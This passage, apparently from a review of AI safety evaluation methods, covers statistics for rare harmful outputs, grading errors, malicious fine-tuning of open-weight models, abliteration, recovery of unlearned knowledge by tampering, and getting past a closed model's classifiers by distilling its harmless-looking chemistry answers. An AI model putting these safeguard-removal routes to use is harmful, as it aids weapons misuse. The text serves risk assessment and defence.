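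An estimate of zero is especially suspect. Importance sampling works only if the altered copy can produce every harmful answer the original can, and in practice it has to produce them often enough to appear in the sample. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe this failure in the related problem of estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that triggered the rarest tokens often found none, and so returned zero for events that do occur.

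### False alarms from the judge

Three million answers are too many for people to read, so a model has to grade them, and its mistakes accumulate as real failures do. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, then 10,000 harmless answers to a request produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)^10,000. A judge that correctly grades 99.99% of harmless answers would therefore report 63% of safe requests as broken.

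This raises doubts about the figures from Angell and colleagues. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 7,400, it would produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74% even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But the same judge also graded Olmo-3-7B, and false alarms alone would produce that model's 17.9% at a rate of about one in 50,000. If the judge is equally reliable on both models, its errors can account for at most 17.9% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the 74% reflects answers that were actually harmful.

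Judges are more reliable on some models than on others. The main evidence is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which people graded 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged at effectively the same cut-off as in the 313-request experiment. The graders found many of them harmless. Four other judges, tested against these human grades, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of harm.

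The coin-flip result makes grading look less reliable than it is, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged. It left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade and make up most of the output in a large test. The human graders also checked only whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so some of the confirmed successes may have been useless to an attacker.

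*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. If a judge reports that an attack broke 80% of requests and people confirm half of the flagged answers, the corrected rate is 40%. This correction is crude when each request has been tried thousands of times, because a request with twenty flagged answers is much more likely to be broken than a request with one. The paper therefore also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. If half of all flags are false and the errors are independent, the chance that five flags are all false is about 3%. The real chance is probably higher, because errors on the same request tend to have a common cause.

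Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also used the StrongREJECT judge, which they describe as designed to raise few false alarms. They report that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks increased success rates by up to 37 percentage points. How much of such a gain is real depends on how p compares with f, because most flags are genuine when p is well above f and most are false when p is well below it, however many answers the tester draws.

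Importance sampling is especially sensitive to a single error by the judge. In the idealised example above, a harmful answer had a weight of 0.0005, but a harmless one would have a weight of 1.25, because the original model produces harmless answers slightly more often than the altered copy. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer among the 500, the estimate rises by 1.25 ÷ 500 = 0.0025, which is 25 times the true probability. A tester should read the flagged answers with the largest weights before trusting the result.

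### Rewording the request

An estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, none intended as a jailbreak. It refused to reword four requests about biological risks, leaving 309. Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. For another request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 14% with a different one.

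The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance, so these figures need a direct check. Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst wording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. A tester with a fixed budget will probably learn more from a few hundred answers to each of many wordings than from 10,000 answers to one.

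Testers who consider many prompts need to estimate the highest elicitation probability among them. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the other 70% well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both sets, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests. The method also has no data above the highest probability in the test set, where the prompts that matter most in a large deployment may lie.

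### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the prompts they tested. Most of them work at Anthropic, and their aim is to predict from a few hundred or thousand prompts what will happen over a much larger number. They define three measures of risk:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
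- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of the n prompts gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues look at the top quantile Q(n), the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Their Gumbel-tail method starts by converting each elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

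ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

At the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which we can call ψₙ, the share is 1/n. So

−ln n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

The equation printed in the paper has ln n − b at this point, which is a sign error. Converting the score back into a probability gives

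−ln Q(n) = e^(−ψₙ) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, which is less than 1, so Q(n) rises towards 100% without passing it.

The top quantile, Q, can rise quickly as the number of prompts grows. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000,000 at 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 at 1,000 prompts. Then −ln Q falls from 13.82 to 9.21, or two thirds of its earlier value. Under the law, −ln Q shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

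| Prompts | −ln Q | Top quantile Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% (forecast) |

At 1.7%, an attacker with that prompt would need about 180 attempts for a 95% chance of success. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the true value at 1,000 prompts were half or double the measured one, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.6% or 3.9%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set instead of two points, but ten is still very few.

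The straight line has some support in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution, and one of them, the Gumbel, has a tail of this shape. The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues expect them to, partly by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls as training increases. The main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

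### How good the forecasts are

In the main test, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions, which had only been pretrained. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution using all the prompts in the test set, so it depended mostly on ordinary prompts.

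| Forecast of worst-query risk | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same error as a factor | about 50 | about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average miss by a factor of 50 is large, though the probabilities were tiny. The misses were also very uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If that covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut the average log error by 0.68 for the Gumbel-tail method but only 0.08 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test prompts and up to 500,000 in the simulated deployment, the average log error was 1.3 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 for the baseline.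 The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, at 0.8 against 3.7.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence containing harmful information. This takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same answer. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. The average log error was 0.17. When no test prompt had reached a 50% probability but one in the larger set later did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, these probabilities were much higher to begin with, which leaves less room for errors measured in powers of ten. A keyword is also weak evidence that an answer would help anyone.

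Underestimating the probability of a harmful output is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a developer may release a model on the strength of the low estimate. Parulekar and Liu account for this by scoring estimators with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. Their own method often scored better than the others when errors in both directions were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it when underestimates were penalized much more. They tested models of at most four layers, so the ranking may not hold for large ones, but the choice between accuracy and caution applies generally. The most accurate estimate is best for deciding where to look for faults, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer a method that errs on the high side, or add a safety margin.

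Jones and colleagues also tested whether their forecasts could help a red team with a fixed budget choose between prompts written by an expensive model and a larger number written by a cheaper one. The forecasts correctly predicted which option would find the higher elicitation probability 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often correct. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

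### How many attempts an attacker gets

Jones et al. and Angell et al. both assume that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose past requests a developer can sample, but much less so for attackers who adapt to the defence, because they search for prompts outside that distribution. A forecast of the worst of 100,000 prompts can be far too low for such attackers. The forecasts also covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test set, while popular services handle billions of requests a day.

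The formulas are too pessimistic in assuming that an attacker can keep trying, because providers of public services close accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions, which would have interrupted the experiments. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then 0.0001 ÷ 0.0101, or about 1%, even for someone prepared to make 10,000 attempts. Without bans, that many attempts would give about a 63% chance of success, and the attacker would need about 100 accounts to match it.

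Filters lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a filter stops 99% of harmful answers, independently from one attempt to the next, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts drops from 63% to 1%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a filter that fails to recognise one kind of harmful answer will probably miss it every time, and an attacker who finds that kind can keep using it.

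Developers are in a good position to make these estimates for their own models. Importance sampling requires the weights, so outside testers can use it only on open-weight models or with the developer's cooperation. Someone with a stolen or downloaded copy could draw 10,000 answers and search for harmful ones, but they could also alter the model, as Angell and colleagues did, so that harmful answers are no longer rare.

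## Fine-tuning and other changes to the model

Each elicitation probability in the previous section applies to one fixed set of weights. Someone who can change the weights can train the model to comply nearly every time, and can also add ability by training it on a chosen task. To find out what such a person could do, an evaluator has to change the model too.

Some companies sell a weaker form of the same access, letting customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can screen the training data. This screening is not always enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. A company that offers such a service therefore has to include fine-tuning when it assesses what a persistent user could get from the model.

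### The cost of removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals was already cheap a few years ago and has since become easier. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A technique called abliteration edits a model's weights directly to remove its ability to refuse, and free software now automates it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists used one such tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, without specialist hardware.

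Many people never need the tool, because others publish models that have already been altered. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counts over 6,000 abliterated models on the hosting site Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. The creator of the tool the journalists used told them that models altered with it had 13 million downloads. That figure is his own, and it doesn't show how many people used the models or how many did so maliciously.

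In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for less capable attackers. They add that the largest open models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which mostly limits their direct misuse to well-resourced groups.

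The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may also use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

With the refusals gone, the risk depends on the model's ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to measure that ability for gpt-oss-120b. They took the role of the attacker before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, as the larger of two open-weight models.

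"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars. It also assumes that the attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would gain much less from the release.

Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. They call the process malicious fine-tuning and divide it into two kinds:

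- Anti-refusal training rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. It brought refusal rates down to nearly 0% while scores on general tests such as GPQA held up.
- Domain-specific capability training tries to make the model as good as possible at a dangerous subject. For biology, the team trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

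The comparison models were a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In cybersecurity, the team compared only with o3, and used its public version because it refused just 0.7% of the time.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
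| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
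| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The long-answer test shows how misleading a released model's score can be. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the experts' roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in lab protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

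Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither change helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The trained model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Three other methods, including imitating a stronger model's successful runs, added at most four points each.

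Repeated attempts would help more, but the model would need many of them. The team fitted a curve to its results and estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but would not significantly advance them, and that its cybersecurity abilities were well below OpenAI's threshold. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

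### How far the conclusion reaches

That conclusion includes the absolute claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss falls below "High", the level in OpenAI's safety framework at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI bases this on a relative claim, that the model does no better overall than o3, which it had judged to be below High. This is reasonable, but fine-tuned gpt-oss may have been only slightly below High. It scored about the same as o3 on the external biology tests, and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss.

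The relative claim is that gpt-oss adds little to what other open models already offer. Wallace and colleagues tested this by comparing gpt-oss, which they had fine-tuned for harm, with rivals they had not fine-tuned. This biases the comparison against their conclusion, because it can make gpt-oss appear to add more than it does. Suppose fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50 and the best rival scores 47 as released. Then gpt-oss appears to add three points, but it adds nothing if the same training would raise the rival to 52.

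The missing test matters more for the overall level of danger. The study did not measure how capable the rivals become after malicious fine-tuning, so "no worse than what is already available" could describe a safe situation or an alarming one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also do not measure ease of use. An attacker could still prefer a model that only matches its rivals on every test if it is cheaper to fine-tune.

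Both claims hold for an attacker with that budget in August 2025. The training sets were fairly small, the scaffolds were simple, and the team did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A state could spend more than seven figures, and any attacker can wait for better methods.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Instead of training a model to refuse, a developer can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a body of dangerous knowledge from a finished model without harming the rest of its knowledge. If unlearning worked, an attacker would gain little by removing the model's refusals.

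Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They saved eight versions at different stages of each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They tried to recover the lost knowledge with five input attacks, which change only the prompt, and six tampering attacks, which change the weights or the activations. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology on which guessing scores about 0.25. The table shows the best version from each method and its conversation score out of 1.

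| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
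| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

For RMU, unlearning cut the score by 0.44. The best input attack recovered 0.08 of that, or 18%, and the best tampering attack recovered 0.31, or 70%. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the method mostly worked. The gap was even larger for RR, where prompts barely moved the score and tampering brought it nearly back to the original.

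TAR resisted tampering best, but this is not much of an achievement because the model could barely hold a conversation afterwards and was nearly useless to everyone.

Recovery was also quick. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Such brief training could hardly have taught the model that much biology from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, where unlearning had only made it harder to reach. Evaluators can use the same kind of fine-tuning to expose sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test.

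### Tampering as a substitute for unknown prompts

Che and colleagues also argue that tampering tests are useful for models whose weights stay secret. Users of such a model can send only prompts, but the developer cannot test prompts that nobody has invented yet. If tampering usually elicits at least as much as any prompt, the developer can tamper with its own copy and use the result as a cautious estimate of what future prompts could elicit.

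The five input attacks served as examples of attacks the developer hadn't foreseen. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five. UK AISI then supplied another input attack, unknown to the co-authors who had built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The other part of the claim is that tampering predicts which models are vulnerable to prompts. The evidence for this comes mostly from milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text or slightly disturbing the activations. Models that were vulnerable to these also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the worst input attack produced a useful but modest improvement. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83, so the share of the variation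 explained (the square of the correlation) rose from about 59% to 69%.

The 65 models are weaker evidence than 65 independent cases would be, because they came from a single base model and versions made by the same method resemble one another. Counting them as nine independent cases would be generous. Even with no failures on nine independent methods, the failure rate on new methods could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/9)). Che and colleagues warn that their data points are not independent and decline to use their significance figures as a formal test.

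A repeat of the experiment used nine existing versions of the same base model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests robustly and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the results of the two. Tampering results did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that uses several turns of conversation.

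The table above contains a small counterexample. On the original model, before any unlearning, the best prompt raised the score to 0.75 and the best tampering attack only to 0.71. This may be noise, but no theorem guarantees that tampering will raise the score more than prompts. The results support using tampering as an extra, usually pessimistic test for models like Llama-3-8B. It is still unknown whether the pattern holds for models many times larger, or for skills that take many steps instead of exam questions.

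An overly pessimistic estimate can also lead a developer to hold back a service that is safe enough. For example, judging the RMU model by its tampering score of 0.57 would overstate by 0.23 what the known prompts could get from it.

Someone with the weights can try tampering methods that the tester did not, so the tester's best tampering score is only a lower bound on the worst-case behaviour that attacker could elicit. Tse and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe tampering simulations as giving "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious, and lists the rigorous estimation of worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

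### Defences meant to survive tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences meant to make safeguards hard to train away. They usually measure a defence's strength by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning the model withstands. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent red-teaming put the best at several hundred. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for defences against adversarial prompts.

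Hossain and colleagues ran the same test on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences. They tried 40 configurations of each of nine tampering attacks on every model, or 7,560 in all. They accepted a configuration only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge exam. Without that condition, an attack could score well by producing a compliant model that was too incompetent to be of much use.

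At least one attack succeeded on every model, including the five with defences. The worst-case harmfulness score on StrongREJECT was above 0.74 out of 1 for all 21 models. StrongREJECT's judges sometimes flag harmless answers as harmful, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but judge error is less likely to explain why every model scored so high.

Many of these defences focus on preventing fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that they leave the harmful knowledge from the original training in place, so an attacker can still bring it out with simpler changes such as abliteration. The paper recommends testing defences against both fine-tuning and these simpler attacks.

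The most promising results come from models that were never taught the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data. These models resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, longer than earlier studies had tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that filtered models are more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after training.

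Training on 300 million tokens is cheap, however. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need 6 × 7 billion × 300 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern data-centre chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about nine hours. The attacker in the gpt-oss study could pay for thousands of such runs, so resistance on this scale would mainly stop people with small budgets. Finding enough of the right text may well be harder for them than paying for the computing.

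How thoroughly the developer filters probably matters too. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in the same way, and the two did about equally well in biology. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the share still leaves plenty to learn from, but a developer can't assume that every reduction will help.

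Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the attacker supplies. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous material it gets from a search tool or a document. They add that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so developers have to guess what to remove.

### Two models used together

All the tests so far involve one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. An open-weight model without refusals will attempt any task, though it may lack the knowledge to do it well. A leading closed model has more of the knowledge but refuses to apply it to weapons. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the closed model's ability could pass to the open one through harmless-looking answers. They fine-tuned open models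 on such answers about chemistry from closed models, then scored the fine-tuned models on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let W be the weak model's score, S the strong model's score without safeguards, and F the weak model's score after fine-tuning. Then

PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

If the weak model scores 20, the strong one 70 and the fine-tuned one 40, the PGR is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The measure depends heavily on the size of the gap between the weak and strong models. If the strong model had scored only 25, a rise of 9 points would give a PGR of 180%, even though it is less than half the 20-point gain in the first case.

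With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, the average PGR was 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or made performance worse. Answers from sciences further from chemistry helped much less than chemistry answers. The open models must therefore have gained subject knowledge from the strong model as well as a better writing style.

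The PGR is based on scores from a language model that compared each answer with reference answers. This grader agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 88% of the time, but it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. In chemistry a single mistake can ruin a whole procedure, so a PGR of 40% doesn't mean that the attacker is 40% of the way to a weapon. The study is stronger evidence that ability can pass between models than of how much practical help the attacker would get.

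The safeguards on the strong model reduced the gain by about a third by restricting the attacker to harmless answers. Training on these gave a PGR of 33.7%, compared with 50.9% for openly harmful ones. The extra classifiers on the system behind Anthropic's 2025 public demo made hardly any difference. They blocked nearly all of the researchers' first set of harmless requests, but the team found others that the classifiers allowed. The PGR was then 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for an unguarded model. The classifiers worked as Anthropic had designed them to, since none of the answers was dangerous in itself.

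The choice of strong model mattered more than its safeguards. When Kaunismaa and colleagues used harmless answers from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model reached 71.1%, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. An open model can therefore become more dangerous after release simply because somebody launches a better closed one.

Suppose the capability threshold is 50 in the earlier example, where the invented scores were 20 for the open model and 70 for the closed one. The open model easily passes its test. The closed model is above the threshold, but its developer can argue that its safeguards work. Using the study's two PGR figures, an attacker who combines the open model with a closed one would score about 39 with the older closed model and about 56 with the newer one. The second score is above the threshold, but neither company's test of its own model would have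 shown this.

How widely this applies is uncertain. The gpt-oss team also trained their model to imitate successful runs by a stronger model, a forerunner of o3, and found no improvement in cybersecurity. Chemistry answers contain a lot of factual detail that one model can learn from another, while breaking into a network depends more on persistence and reacting to what happens, which may be harder to copy. Two results from different subjects and training set-ups aren't enough to tell whether it is.

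Attackers can also combine models without any training, by splitting a task and sending each part to whichever model will do it. With fine-tuning, however, they need the closed model only once, so the provider can't stop them afterward by closing their account.

No single developer is well placed to prevent this. The closed model's provider sees only ordinary chemistry questions, and blocking them all would deny help to many honest customers. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could vet users before giving them advanced scientific help, and that open-weight developers could test for this kind of gain before release, taking into account that later closed models will be stronger. They don't claim that either measure would be enough.

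### Open-weight releases in 2026

Testing after malicious fine-tuning has spread beyond OpenAI. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released an open-weight model called Inkling on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company tested it with its own evaluations, hired four outside organisations to attack it, and ran a fine-tuning study meant to bring out its worst-case abilities. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

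That is the same relative claim that OpenAI made for gpt-oss, and it has a weakness that appears only over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model scores three points above the best already available, and everyone agrees that three points is too small to matter. After ten releases, the best available score has risen by 30 points, even though every model passed the test. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and recommended judging open releases by absolute risk as well.

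Thinking Machines Lab accepts that matching existing models is not sufficient, and says it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility or ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. Considering these factors addresses ease of use, but would not stop the scores from slowly rising.

Tse and colleagues propose setting the threshold lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't add safeguards later or choose who gets it. They also want developers to periodically review whether a run of small increases has changed what is safe to release. They treat worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release, which is notable because their framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

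Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the framework. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through the company's servers, and the company released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. A staged release lets a developer see how people attack the model while the developer can still withdraw it.

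## Tools, computing power and methods found after release

An attacker can also get more out of a model without modifying its weights, by changing the software around it (the scaffold) or letting it work longer. In September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

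The standard scaffold works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider-specific scaffold uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold (score and rounded cost) | Provider-specific scaffold (score and rounded cost) |
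|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use maximum reasoning. The better scaffold was also cheaper. Astra scored 34 points higher in it with reasoning turned off than in the standard scaffold with reasoning at maximum.

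OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in reporting high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra suggest the same effect. Both settings were ordinary options in OpenAI's programming interface, so a persistent user could have turned them on.

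ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold to compare models on equal terms. That makes sense for a ranking, but an attacker has no reason to accept the same restriction. Comparing scores from different scaffolds is also misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same scaffold.

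Cybersecurity has older examples. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) write that Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory-corruption task in CyberSecEval 2, and that Google's Project Zero then raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises, five weeks of work raised the score from 40% to 92%. Petrov and Volkov attribute both InterCode scores to GPT-4o, but the paper they cite for the 40% is from 2023, before that model's release in 2024, so a newer model may account for part of the gain.

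Results like these become outdated because the methods for using a model improve while its weights stay the same. A score from March can be too low by September if somebody has published a better scaffold or if tokens have become cheap enough to use ten times as many.

### METR's elicitation procedure

Testers can't try every scaffold that anyone might build. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) proposed studying the model's failures and judging which ones another team could easily fix. The aim is to estimate what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of it first.

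1. The tester does basic elicitation. This means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and work independently, and giving it at least a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the tester uses the best.
2. The tester runs the model on development tasks and sorts the failures into the three kinds in the table below.
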